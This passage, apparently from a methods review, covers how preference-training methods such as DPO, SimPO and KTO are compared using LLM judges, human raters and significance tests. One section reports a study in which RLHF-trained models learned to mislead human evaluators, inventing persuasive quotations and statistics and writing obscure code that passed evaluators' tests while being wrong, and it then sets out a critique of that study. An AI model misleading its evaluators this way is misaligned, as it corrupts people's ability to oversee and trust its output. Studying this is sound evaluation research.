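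The correlation of −0.27 at 0.6B comes from only nine settings, so the true correlation could easily be 0 or slightly positive. Mahadik and colleagues suggest that the smallest models' answers may have been too similar for the judges to separate. The same could happen with larger models if two methods are nearly equal. At least at 4B, the nine settings included some very poor ones, which judges can agree about more easily than the best versions of DPO and SimPO. High agreement in this study therefore doesn't guarantee high agreement when comparing well-tuned methods.

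Agreement between judges also doesn't show that they are right. If the judge in the first example had a colleague with the same preference for long answers, both judges and their average would give A 54%. Real judges share biases too. Four of Soumik's five judges preferred markdown far more often than the human readers did. A method that adds markdown could win with all four, and their agreement would make the result look more trustworthy. Mahadik and colleagues also say their test can't rule out biases common to both judges or effects of the shared prompts.

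A panel of judges has the same weakness. It can average out errors that differ between judges, but Feng and colleagues found that even consistency improved only slightly. On close pairs, a panel of three strong models gave inconsistent verdicts on 24.5% of comparisons when the order of the responses changed, compared with 25.0% for its best member alone.

Choosing judges from different companies reduces the risk of family preference and preference leakage, but it doesn't remove the bias toward length or markdown that many models share. Researchers can test for that bias by having another model add markdown or filler to B's answers without changing the content, then having the judges compare the edited versions with the originals. If the edited versions win 60% of the time with every judge, a lead of a few points for a method that writes in this style is weak evidence of better content. Researchers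 need human labels to find out whether people would react to the style in the same way. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) also uses human labels to correct a judge's biases.

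## Checking the result with human evaluators

Human evaluators can reveal whether a method's lead comes from a bias toward length or markdown that several LLM judges share. For qualities such as helpfulness and tone, the intended users' preferences are also close to what researchers want to measure. But a person can prefer a wrong answer without noticing the mistake. People also often disagree, so a small study may not show which of two methods is better.

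### Experts, crowds and public arenas

Researchers who need careful judgements usually recruit a few experts or trained raters. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2026), three experts compared models' answers with reference answers on one criterion at a time, such as factual accuracy or conciseness. For *TUR-DPO* (2026), which introduces a variant of DPO, two raters judged 200 items on each of two tasks, and adjudication settled their disagreements. Some studies collect ratings instead of comparisons. In *PolyAlign* (Sai Teja, Khan and colleagues, 2026), four people each rated the same 500 English answers, 100 from each of five methods, for usefulness, answerability and naturalness.

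Crowd workers are easier to recruit than experts but know less about specialist subjects. For *KTO* (2024), which introduced the method of that name, workers at an annotation company chose between a model's reply and the reply in the original dataset. They skipped questions that needed expertise, such as coding, which cut the sample from 256 prompts to 214. The win rate therefore leaves out some of the questions on which lay raters would find mistakes hardest to spot.

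In a public arena, visitors write their own prompts and vote on the answers. This gives researchers real requests and many raters, but little control over what people ask or who votes. Even a couple of thousand votes can leave wide margins of error. *DSArena* (2026), an arena for AI agents that write data science reports, collected 2,038 votes, and its top two models were 133 rating points apart, with a 95% interval of 73 to 196. An arena with an interval that wide could fail to detect leads the size of SimPO's over DPO in the SimPO paper.

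### How often people agree

Human evaluators agree much less often when the two answers are close in quality. In the original DPO paper, two volunteers judged each pair of summaries of Reddit posts. They agreed on 87% of comparisons between PPO at its best sampling temperature and PPO at a much worse one, but on only 65% of comparisons between DPO and PPO.

| Raters and material | Kappa |
|---|---|
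| Two raters, dialogue and Reddit summaries (*TUR-DPO*) | 0.63 to 0.71 |
| Volunteers, PPO at two temperatures (DPO paper) | about 0.54 |
| Volunteers, DPO against PPO (DPO paper) | about 0.28 |
| Researchers relabelling arena prompts (Lushtaku and colleagues) | about 0.2 |

The two kappas for the DPO paper can be calculated from its agreement rates and win rates. The kappa for arena prompts may be so low partly because anyone who relabels a visitor's prompt has to guess what the visitor wanted.

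These low rates can make LLM judges look as good as people. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found that this impression can come from an unfair comparison, in which researchers compare the judge with several people's pooled label but compare people only with each other. Suppose each person independently picks the better answer 75% of the time. Two people then agree on 62.5% of answer pairs, while a majority vote of three is right on 84.4%. A judge that is right only 72% of the time would match the majority on 65.1% of pairs, so it would appear to beat the people, but a fourth person would match the majority on 67.2%. With a matched baseline like this, people did better than the judges overall on all three of the study's benchmarks.

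### Approval without correctness

People have biases that a model can learn to exploit. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) cite earlier findings that people overlook subtle errors and approve flawed answers that are assertive, flattering or long. They test whether ordinary preference training makes this worse.

The researchers used two tasks with known answers. In one, a version of Llama 2 7B chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model wrote programs for APPS problems. Both models went through SFT, then PPO. For the story questions, the researchers tried two reward models, a general one trained on Chatbot Arena votes and one trained on people's ratings of such arguments. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests,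 because a pilot study had shown that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests.

Human evaluators then judged answers the model wrote before and after PPO, without knowing which version had written them. The 35 evaluators for the story questions had three minutes per answer, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program. Each task had 250 questions. The false positive rate in the table is the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted, counting only questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

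| Task | Change in approval | False positives before PPO | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Story questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. A study that measured only approval would have reported a clear improvement each time.

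Wen and colleagues also looked at how the evaluators went wrong. After PPO, the story model invented more convincing quotations and statistics and stopped contradicting itself halfway through an argument. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so the evaluators relied more on their own tests, and some wrong programs passed all of them. In one example, the program written before PPO passed 58.3% of the official tests and the one written after passed 26.8%, yet only the second passed every test the evaluator wrote. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after PPO, so they hadn't become careless.

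But the training set-up had serious problems. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code and found that it cut the stories so short that about 86 to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*). The reward models weren't given the story. PPO therefore had almost no way to make the answers more correct, but it could still make them more persuasive.

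They reran the version with the general reward model, using Llama 3.1, full stories and a few other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during PPO, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original run. When they kept Llama 3.1 but went back to the shortened stories, the model again learnt little. The programming task had a milder form of the same fault, with roughly a third of the problem descriptions cut off.

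Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study or rerun the other two versions. The original human results still show that people can approve more of a model's answers even when correctness hasn't improved. But those results are poor evidence of how often this happens in a well-built training run, and the rerun suggests that a model that can earn reward by being right may mostly do that. The study also used only PPO, so it doesn't show whether DPO or SimPO would mislead people more or less than PPO does.

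Anyone comparing methods should score correctness separately when an answer key or program test is available. Otherwise, evaluators need the source material and enough time to check the answer against it.

### When people and judges score the same models

The paper that introduced DPO included the earliest human check on it. Twenty-five volunteers, mostly Stanford students, compared Reddit summaries from three models with summaries from PPO at a sampling temperature of 0. GPT-4 judged the same comparisons with two prompts. The simple prompt asked which summary covered the important points better, and the other also asked which was more concise.

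| Model tested against PPO at temperature 0 | GPT-4, simple prompt | GPT-4, concise prompt | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 47% | 54% | 58% |
| SFT | 27% | 32% | 43% |
| PPO at temperature 1 | 13% | 12% | 17% |

These models rank in the same order in all three columns. But PPO beat DPO under the simple prompt, while DPO beat PPO under the concise one. The researchers used the concise prompt for their main results because its win rates were closer to the human ones. Without the human study, they would have had little basis for choosing between the two prompts.

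Choosing the prompt by agreement rate would have meant choosing the wrong one. On the DPO summaries, GPT-4 agreed with individual people 70% of the time with the simple prompt and 67% with the concise one, but the simple prompt's errors favored one side more heavily. The human result isn't overwhelming, because 58% of 272 votes is only about 2.3 standard errors above an even split, after allowing for most pairs having two votes.

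Human evaluators and GPT-4 also ranked the methods in the same order in the *KTO* paper, which compared Mistral 7B models trained with KTO and DPO. People preferred KTO's replies to the dataset's on 72.9% of prompts and DPO's on 62.1%. GPT-4 preferred them on 65.2% and 60.0%. The human gap of 10.8 points was statistically significant, but GPT-4's gap of 5.2 points was not. Random errors in GPT-4's judgments could explain its smaller gap, but the difference between the two gaps is also small enough to be due to chance.

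The human scores in *TUR-DPO* cover SFT, DPO, PPO and the new method, each against the same strong language model.

| Task | SFT | DPO | PPO | TUR-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and Harmless dialogue | 58.2% | 64.7% | 67.9% | 67.2% |
| Reddit summaries | 55.9% | 60.5% | 63.7% | 64.1% |

PPO led DPO by 3.2 points on both tasks, or about six items out of 200. The Stanford volunteers preferred DPO on Reddit summaries, so human evaluation, like LLM judging, hasn't settled which method is better. Both human studies are small, and they used different models, training recipes and opponents.

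A paper can also include a human study that doesn't check its ranking of methods. Janiak and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B to judge versions of LLaMA 7B trained with SFT, PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO, and reported strong agreement between this judge and their three experts. But the experts rated answers from only four other models: Llama 3.1 70B itself, Command R+, Mistral NeMo and Mixtral 8×7B. The study therefore doesn't show whether people would rank the five methods in the same order.

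Agreement also varied by criterion. The judge matched the experts on 98.4% of verdicts about accepting harmful requests, 77.6% on factual accuracy and 63.2% on conciseness. Conciseness is one of the criteria on which the methods differed most. On prompts like those in training, at a low sampling temperature, the judge rated 66% of the SFT model's answers at least as concise as the reference, compared with 49% of DPO's and 43% of KTO's. Anyone relying on the 6-point gap between DPO and KTO would want human ratings of those two models.

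The safety results are more reliable, mainly because some gaps are very large. By the judge's ratings, the SFT model complied with 91% of one set of harmful prompts and the DPO model with 3%, a difference that judge errors are unlikely to explain. The 98.4% agreement is less informative than it looks, because two raters will agree nearly every time if the models being rated almost always refuse.

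### Correcting a judge with a small human sample

Researchers can use human labels to estimate a judge's error rates and then adjust its score. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a formula that epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests. Suppose people would prefer a model's answer on a share $\theta$ of prompts. Let $q_1$ be the judge's accuracy when people prefer the model, and $q_0$ its accuracy when people prefer the opponent. The judge awards the model a win either correctly, on the prompts it really won, or by mistake, on those it lost. The judged win rate is therefore

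$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta)$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives the corrected win rate:

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Take an invented case with a judged win rate of 56%, where the judge is right on 75% of the wins and 65% of the losses:

$$\theta = \frac{0.56 + 0.65 - 1}{0.65 + 0.75 - 1} = \frac{0.21}{0.40} = 0.525$$

The judge was too generous, and the corrected win rate is 52.5%. But the two accuracies are themselves estimates. If the judge scored $n$ prompts, and people labelled $m_1$ wins and $m_0$ losses to measure the accuracies, the standard error is approximately

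$$\frac{1}{q_0+q_1-1}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{(1-\theta)^2 q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \frac{\theta^2 q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}$$

With the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2 and 100 human labels of each kind, the three terms under the square root are 0.00031, 0.00051 and 0.00052. The square root of their sum is 0.0366. Dividing by 0.40 gives a standard error of 0.091, so the 95% interval is 52.5% plus or minus about 18 points, or roughly 35% to 70%. Lee and colleagues add adjustments for small samples, which change the interval very little.

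Much of the error comes from dividing by 0.40, which multiplies every source of error by 2.5. A judge that guessed at random would have $q_0 + q_1 = 1$, and no number of labels could correct its results.

### What the human labels are worth

The same 200 labels could have gone directly into a human win rate. The table compares the options for this example.

| Method | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Judge's raw score, 805 prompts | ±3.4 points, around a biased value |
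| Judge corrected with 200 human labels | ±17.9 points |
| The same, with unlimited judged prompts | ±15.7 points |
| Human votes alone on 200 prompts | ±6.9 points |

Human votes alone are far more precise than the corrected score. Even with unlimited answers from the judge, which may be nearly free in this example, the correction would need about 1,030 human labels to match the precision of 200 direct votes.

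The correction is worthwhile only with a much better judge. Lee and colleagues show that if a judge is equally accurate on wins and losses, its accuracy must exceed about 85% before the corrected score can be more precise than the same number of human votes. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena comparisons was accurate enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough when estimating GPT-4's win rate. Judges agree with people more easily when two models differ greatly in quality, so comparisons of two methods applied to one base model are among the cases where the correction is least likely to help.

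Correcting the scores can even make a ranking worse. Lee and colleagues took six models with known human win rates on Chatbot Arena and repeatedly used 10% of the votes to estimate the judge's accuracy. With Gemini 3 Flash as judge, the raw scores never put all six models in the right order, but the corrected scores did so 37% of the time. With GPT-4.1, the raw scores gave the right order 86% of the time and the corrected scores only 46%. The raw ranking was already good, so the correction mostly added noise. When they used 40% of the votes to estimate the judge's accuracy, the corrected scores gave the right order 75% of the time and the raw scores 61%.

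A simpler correction can need fewer labels. Researchers subtract the human win rate from the judge's win rate on a random sample of the test prompts, then subtract that difference from the judge's overall win rate. In the example above, this would give about ±8.3 points with 200 labels. It is still less precise than the human votes alone, and it requires labels from the same mix of wins and losses as the test. Lee and colleagues' formula remains valid when that mix changes, as long as the judge's two accuracies stay the same.

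### Separate error rates for each method

A judge's accuracy can easily differ between methods. Suppose people like methods A and B equally, and each wins half its comparisons with a common opponent. If the judge is biased towards B's formatting, it will correctly count more of B's wins but also wrongly count more of B's losses as wins.

| | Accuracy on wins | Accuracy on losses | Judged win rate | Corrected with A's accuracies | Corrected with its own |
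|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 75% | 65% | 55% | 50% | 50% |
| Method B | 85% | 55% | 65% | 75% | 50% |

The raw scores show a false lead of 10 points for B. Correcting both methods with accuracies measured on A increases that false lead to 25 points. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that length, style or the type of prompt may break the assumption that accuracy is constant, and suggest measuring accuracy separately for groups such as short and long answers. When the groups are training methods, researchers need separate labels for each method.

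Real accuracies can be lower than those in the example. The figures in the *KTO* paper imply that GPT-4 agreed with people on roughly 73% of the KTO model's wins but only 56% of its losses. For the DPO model, the rates were about 71% and 58%. These are rough estimates, because GPT-4 appears to have judged more prompts than the people did, and the samples are too small to show whether the rates really differ between the two methods. In *TUR-DPO*, the correlation between the judge's preferences and people's was 0.57 on the SFT model's answers, 0.61 on DPO's, 0.66 on PPO's and 0.68 on the new method's, which is a reason to doubt that the same pair of accuracies applies to every method.

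Human raters can have the same problem when the aim is to measure correctness. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, evaluators correctly rejected 70% of the wrong programs before PPO and 52% afterwards. A correction based on their labels would reproduce their mistakes, because the formula treats the human labels as correct.

In the earlier example, measuring a judge's accuracy separately for A and B would take about 400 labels, and the gap between the two corrected scores would still have a 95% interval of about ±25 points. If people instead compared A's answers directly with B's on 400 different prompts, the interval would be about ±5 points.

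## Deciding whether a small difference is real

If researchers trained and tested the same method twice, they would get two different scores. A gap between two methods is evidence about the methods only if it is larger than the gaps that chance produces between equally good ones. Chance enters a comparison at five points:

| Source of chance | What could have turned out differently | In the usual error bar? |
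|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Another sample of prompts might suit one method better | yes |
| Answers | The model might write a better or worse answer to the same prompt | yes, mixed in with the prompts |
| Judge | The judge might give another verdict on the same answers | random errors yes, biases no |
| Training seed | Another order of the training data would give a different model | no |
| Choice of settings | The best of many runs is partly the luckiest | no |

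Researchers usually calculate the error bar from how much the results vary across prompts. Randomness in the answers and verdicts adds to that variation, so the error bar includes it even if nobody measured it separately. But a lucky training run can raise a model's scores on many prompts at once, and an error bar calculated from that run alone doesn't account for this.

### Two methods that each win 28%

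Suppose two methods each beat the opponent on about 28% of AlpacaEval 2's 805 prompts, which is close to the best scores that Gorbatovski and colleagues got with Llama 3.1 8B. If each prompt is a win or a loss, the standard error of either score is

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{0.28 \times 0.72}{805}} = 0.0158$$

or 1.6 points. For the gap between the two scores, it is

$$\sqrt{2s^2(1-\rho) + 2t^2}$$

$\rho$ is the correlation between the two methods' results across prompts, and $t$ is the standard deviation of a method's score across training seeds. The last column of the table is 1.96 standard errors, the smallest gap that is significant at the 5% level.

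| Assumptions | Standard error of the gap | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|
| Results are independent, no seed noise | 2.2 points | 4.4 points |
| Correlation of 0.5 across prompts, no seed noise | 1.6 | 3.1 |
| Correlation of 0.5, seed noise of 1 point | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| Correlation of 0.5, seed noise of 2.7 points | 4.1 | 8.1 |

With one training run per method, only gaps above about 4 points can be distinguished from noise, even if seed noise is as low as 1 point. The correlation and the seed noise are assumptions here. Researchers can calculate the correlation from their per-prompt results, but must train more models to measure the seed noise.

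Checking whether two error bars overlap, as readers often do, is too strict a test. Each score in this example has a 95% interval of ±3.1 points, so the intervals overlap until the gap reaches 6.2 points, well above the first three thresholds in the table.

Standard errors on AlpacaEval 2 can be somewhat smaller than they would be if each comparison were scored as a simple win or loss, because the benchmark averages the judge's probabilities, which vary less than zeros and ones. For SimPO on Llama 3.1 8B, Gorbatovski and colleagues report a standard error of 1.29 points on the raw win rate, while simple wins and losses would give 1.54.

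Standard errors on length-controlled win rates need more care. They are about 0.8 points for the Llama 3.1 8B models but only 0.06 for IPO and 0.10 for SimPO on Mistral 7B, although both use the same 805 prompts. If the Mistral errors are right, IPO's 1.5-point lead over SimPO is more than 12 standard errors. Yet on raw win rates SimPO leads by 1.5 points, with a standard error of 1.3 on each score. The Mistral errors may be so small because the software calculates them from the regression's predictions for each prompt, which can be almost identical across prompts while the model's estimated advantage, θ, is still uncertain.

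### Comparing results prompt by prompt

A paired test uses the fact that both methods answered the same prompts. With a correlation of 0.5, both methods in the example would win on about 144 prompts and both would lose on about 499, and these prompts don't help to separate them. On the other 162, one method would win and the other would lose. If the methods are equally good, each is equally likely to win on any of these 162 prompts. A split of 94 to 68, a gap of 3.2 points, would be just uneven enough to count as significant.

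When the results are grades or probabilities, researchers subtract B's score from A's on every prompt. The standard error of the average difference is the standard deviation of these differences divided by the square root of the number of prompts.

Bootstrapping gives a similar answer without a formula:

1. Draw 805 prompts at random from the original 805, allowing repeats, and keep both methods' results for each prompt together.
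2. Calculate the gap between the methods on this new set.
3. Repeat several thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the gaps.

Resampling also works for scores with no simple formula for the error. For a length-controlled win rate, researchers should refit the regression in every draw so that the interval reflects the uncertainty in the regression coefficients.

Pairing results by problem can greatly narrow the interval for the difference between two methods. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) tested ways to combine five reward models that choose among 32 answers to each of 120 GSM8K problems. A weighted average of the reward models chose a correct answer on 10.8% of problems (95% interval 5.8 to 16.7%), and a plain average did so on 10.0% (5.0 to 15.8%). If the two results were independent, the interval for the difference would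 be about 15 percentage points wide. The paired bootstrap interval was about 6 points wide, from −1.7 to 4.2. It includes zero, so it doesn't show that either rule is better, but it rules out larger differences that the separate intervals would allow.

Researchers can also reduce the standard error by sampling several answers to each prompt. In an invented example, a model has a 46% chance of winning on half the prompts and a 10% chance on the other half, so its average is 28%. With one answer per prompt, the standard error is 1.6 points. With four, it falls to 1.0, because most of the variation came from random differences between answers to the same prompt. The gain would be smaller if the model almost always won on some prompts and almost always lost on others.

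### Why prompts can't stand in for seeds

Testing on more prompts gives a more precise comparison of two trained models, but it doesn't show whether the same method would win if someone trained both models again. In the example with 1 point of seed noise, the gap between two single runs would have a standard error of 1.4 points even with unlimited prompts, so a lead of up to 2.8 points could still be due to chance in training.

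Afrin and Shihab trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with DPO in two ways, once on prompts that several reward models disagreed about and once on random prompts. They repeated this with three seeds and scored the models on 120 prompts with a separate reward model. The models trained on the disagreement prompts scored higher with every seed, by 0.035, 0.033 and 0.002 on the reward model's scale.

The mean lead is 0.023 and its standard error is 0.011. With three base models, the 95% interval is the mean ± 4.30 standard errors, or −0.023 to 0.069. All three leads are positive, but the interval includes zero.

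An exact test supports the same conclusion. If the two approaches were equally good, each lead would be as likely to be negative as positive, which gives $2^3 = 8$ equally likely patterns of signs. Two of the eight have a mean at least as far from zero as the observed mean, so p = 0.25. No set of three leads can give a smaller two-sided p-value. The smallest possible p-value is 0.063 with five seeds and 0.031 with six, so this test needs at least six paired seeds to reach the 5% level.

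The 360 results from three seeds and 120 prompts are not independent, because all 120 results from a seed come from the same pair of trained models. If one of those models turned out unusually well by chance, that affects all 120. Treating the results as independent often makes a finding look too certain, although here it gave p = 0.41, probably because scores varied so much between prompts.

Picking the best of many settings also favors lucky runs, and the winning run's error bar doesn't account for how many others were tried. Retraining with the chosen settings and new seeds removes this bias, as long as the final evaluation prompts weren't used to choose the settings.

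### How much seeds can change a result

Seed noise may be larger than 1 point. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses online DPO to compare random choice of training pairs with active selection, which looks for pairs that should be more informative. It covers four models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, three kinds of data and several judges, with three seeds for each combination. Across the 54 reported results, the median standard deviation between seeds was 2.7 points of win rate, with a range from 0.1 to 38.7. These figures also include some noise from the evaluation, and online DPO may vary more than offline DPO.

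The largest standard deviations come from runs that collapsed. With Llama 3.2 3B, a weak reward model and prompts about harmlessness, random choice had a mean win rate of 73.7% and a standard deviation of 38.7 points. Two runs at about 96% and one at about 29% would produce those figures. A researcher who trained only once would probably have reported a win rate near 96% and missed the failure.

Active selection scored 96.5% in the same setting, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, and Oh and colleagues suggest that it may prevent collapses in fragile set-ups. But with the same model and reward model on UltraFeedback, random choice was stable at 80.7%, while active selection averaged 43.9% with a standard deviation of 34.1 points. Three seeds are too few to estimate how often either approach fails. When collapse is possible, listing the individual scores is more useful than reporting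 a mean and standard deviation, because the mean may not be close to any run's score.

### Seeds that changed nothing

Running several seeds helps only if the seed affects the training, and in Li's original runs it didn't. A component called DistributedSampler sets the order of the training examples, using a seed of 0 unless it is given another. Li's software didn't pass it the run's seed, so every run used the examples in the same order. The models also started from the same weights and the calculations were deterministic, so runs that differed only in their seed produced identical models. For example, DPO at 1.5 billion parameters scored 51.18% on GSM8K with each of the seeds 42, 123 and 456.

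The fault produces a standard deviation of 0.0, which is easy to mistake for a sign that the method is very stable. Li found the cause, corrected it and retrained five methods at this size.

| Method | Score with the fault | Three corrected runs | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.7 | 53.9, 55.2, 54.0 | 54.4 |
| IPO | 52.4 | 52.5, 52.2, 52.0 | 52.2 |
| KTO | 51.7 | 51.3, 53.2, 48.9 | 51.2 |
| DPO | 51.2 | 49.6, 49.4, 48.2 | 49.1 |
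| SimPO | 43.4 | 36.9, 38.1, 41.1 | 38.7 |

The ranking stayed the same, but the gaps changed. DPO was 0.5 points behind KTO in the original runs and 2.1 behind in the corrected ones. Its original score was higher than all three of its corrected scores, so the fixed order of examples had probably helped DPO by chance.

The standard deviations in Li's table of corrected runs also slightly underestimate seed noise, because they were calculated by dividing by the number of runs rather than by that number minus one. This gives 0.61 points instead of 0.75 for DPO, and 2.0 instead of 2.8 for the two DPO runs at 3 billion parameters, which scored 16.5% and 12.4%.

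Researchers can check whether the random seed is taking effect by training briefly with two different seeds and comparing the losses. If the losses match to the last digit, the seed is probably not reaching the part of the program that should use it.

### Twenty versions of DPO

Li also compared DPO with 19 other preference losses, training the 1.5-billion-parameter model with five seeds per loss, 100 runs in all. The table shows DPO and seven of the other losses, with intervals calculated from Li's means and standard deviations.

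| Loss | Mean GSM8K score | Standard deviation between seeds | Lead over DPO | 95% interval for the lead | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9 | 0.6 | 4.1 | 1.3 to 6.9 | 0.013 |
| DPOP | 53.6 | 1.8 | 3.9 | 0.8 to 6.9 | 0.019 |
| IPO | 52.4 | 0.8 | 2.6 | −0.2 to 5.4 | 0.061 |
| KTO | 50.5 | 2.1 | 0.7 | −2.5 to 3.9 | 0.62 |
| Hinge | 49.9 | 2.4 | 0.1 | −3.3 to 3.5 | 0.94 |
| DPO | 49.8 | 2.3 | | | |
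| AlphaPO | 41.7 | 5.1 | −8.1 | −14.4 to −1.8 | 0.020 |
| SimPO | 38.2 | 2.1 | −11.5 | −14.7 to −8.3 | below 0.0001 |

ORPO's lead would be significant if it were the only comparison, but it is one of 19. If every loss were equally good and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be $1 - 0.95^{19}$, or 62%.

Li used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. A difference then counts as significant only if its p-value is below 0.05/19, or 0.0026. Only SimPO's difference from DPO meets that threshold, and SimPO did worse, possibly because Li gave it an unusually small β. Li concludes that changing the loss brings negligible gains and that the apparent improvements are noise.

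It is correct that no loss beat DPO at the corrected threshold, but this doesn't show that the losses are equal. The Bonferroni correction keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%, but it misses many real differences. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, a common alternative, limits the expected share of false alarms among the results it flags. With a limit of 5%, it flags only SimPO here. With a limit of 10%, it flags ORPO and DPOP as better than DPO, and AlphaPO and SimPO as worse.

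ORPO's lead of 4.1 points is probably an overestimate, since it is the largest of 19. If all the losses were equally good and had DPO's seed noise, the highest scorer among the other 19 would still lead DPO by about 2 points on average, which is about half of ORPO's lead.

The means as a group also vary more than chance would explain. The 18 means other than the two lowest, SimPO and AlphaPO, have a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Given the variation between seeds, chance alone would produce about 1.1. In an F-test, the ratio of the two variances is about 5, which would be very rare if the 18 losses were equally good. So at least some of these losses probably do differ on these 1,319 problems with the settings Li used.

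IPO led DPO by 2.6 points in this test and by 3.2 points in the separate set of three corrected runs (95% interval about 1.5 to 4.8). Neither result is conclusive after allowing for the number of methods compared, but together they are a reason to repeat the comparison.

Li also reports, in an appendix, that 12 of the 20 loss functions ended with identical training losses across all five seeds because of the DistributedSampler fault. Yet the scores of all 20 vary between seeds, with standard deviations of 0.6 to 5.1 points. Identical models should get nearly identical scores on GSM8K, because Li turned random sampling off. If those 12 did repeat the same training, their variation in scores must come from something other than training, and the p-values and intervals don't measure what they appear to.

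The test also treats the GSM8K problems as fixed. Its intervals cover seeds but not prompts, the opposite of the usual error bar.

### What five seeds could detect

The power of a test is its chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. Li states that five seeds give 80% power to detect a gap of 1 point, but the standard deviations in the table imply far less. If both methods vary by 2.27 points between seeds, as DPO did, a test at the usual 5% significance level would detect a true gap of 1 point only about 10% of the time.

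| Seeds per method | Smallest true gap found 80% of the time |
|---|---|
| 3 | 7.0 points |
| 5 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 3.0 |
| 20 | 2.1 |
| 80 | 1.0 |

With five seeds, 90% power would require a true gap of 5.3 points. At the corrected significance threshold of 0.0026, even 80% power would require a gap of about 7.7 points. A loss function that was truly 4 points better than DPO would therefore usually have failed to reach significance at that threshold.

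Li also expresses the 1-point claim as a Cohen's d of 0.8, which means a gap of 0.8 standard deviations. With DPO's seed noise, a gap that size would be 1.8 points, not 1. Detecting it with 80% power takes about 26 seeds per method, and five seeds per method give about 20% power.

Testing for a 1-point gap would be feasible at this size. At 20 minutes per DPO run, 80 runs for each of two methods would take around 53 GPU-hours. The same number of runs with a 7-billion-parameter model, at six hours each, would take about 960 GPU-hours. Seed noise may also differ at that size, so researchers would need a few trial runs to measure it before choosing the number of seeds.

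The standard deviation is hard to estimate from a few runs. ORPO's value of 0.6 points, estimated from five seeds, has a 95% interval of roughly 0.4 to 1.7. A method may look unusually stable over five runs by chance, and a power calculation based on that low standard deviation would then underestimate the number of seeds needed.

### A permutation test with 70 outcomes

Researchers who can't repeat every run can sometimes compare groups of methods instead of individual ones. Gorbatovski and colleagues found that pairwise losses, which depend on the gap between two answers' scores, do better than pointwise ones. They checked this with a permutation test, which estimates how unusual the result would be if the labels "pairwise" and "pointwise" were assigned at random.

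The test divides the eight methods into two groups of four in all 70 possible ways, each time subtracting one group's mean score from the other's. The p-value is the share of divisions that give a difference at least as large as the real one. On AlpacaEval 2 with Llama 3.1 8B, the pairwise losses led by 5.1 points on length-controlled win rates, a larger difference than any other division gave, so p = 1/70 = 0.014.

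| Benchmark | Llama 3.2 3B: pairwise lead | p | Llama 3.1 8B: pairwise lead | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 0.49 | 0.057 | 5.13 | 0.014 |
| AlpacaEval 2, raw | 1.51 | 0.014 | 7.36 | 0.014 |
| Arena-Hard | 1.40 | 0.014 | 4.85 | 0.014 |
| MT-Bench (grades from 1 to 10) | 0.01 | 0.443 | 0.25 | 0.014 |

The test can't give a p-value below 0.014, however large the lead. On Arena-Hard, a 1.4-point lead with the smaller model and a 4.9-point lead with the larger one have the same p-value, because in both cases all four pairwise losses beat all four pointwise ones. Readers therefore need the size of the lead as well as the p-value. A Bonferroni correction for the eight tests in the table would require a p-value below 0.006, which this test can't produce.

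This is a one-sided test, so it counts only divisions in which the pairwise group leads. The smallest p-value a two-sided version could give is 2/70, or 0.029. The p-values are also valid only if the researchers chose the two groups before seeing the scores. If someone notices a pattern in the results and then tests the grouping that fits it, the p-value will be too small. The four results for the 8B model all come from the same eight trained models, so they are much weaker evidence than four independent confirmations.

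Even so, seed noise affects a comparison of two groups less than a comparison of two methods. If each score carries 1 point of seed noise, the resulting standard error is 1.4 points for the gap between two single runs and 0.7 for the gap between two groups of four. A pairwise lead of 5.1 points is about seven times the standard error for groups. ORPO and DPO, both in the pairwise group, differ by 1.4 points, which is no more than the noise expected between two single runs. The permutation test gives no evidence about which of them is better.

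### Seeds in recent papers

Some papers on new methods now report several seeds, but often not for the comparison where seeds matter most. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) introduces RePO, a variant of DPO that treats a preference as a judgement of how far an answer falls short of the best one. Its main tables give one score per method, with no error bars. On AlpacaEval 2 with pretrained Qwen3 models, RePO beat DPO by 12.7 points at 1.7 billion parameters and by 22.2 at 4 billion. Noise of the size discussed above is unlikely to explain leads that large, but differences in tuning could.

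RePO led KTO by 1.9 and 2.8 points on the same benchmark, but KTO was ahead on Arena-Hard at both sizes. Repeated runs would be most useful for this pair. However, the five-seed experiment that Kim and colleagues report compares a simplified version of RePO only with DPO, on two other base models and five maths tests.

One of those tests, AMC23, has only 40 problems. In the main results for the 4-billion-parameter model, KTO scored 55.0% and RePO 42.5%, a difference of five problems. Each score has a standard error of nearly 8 points.

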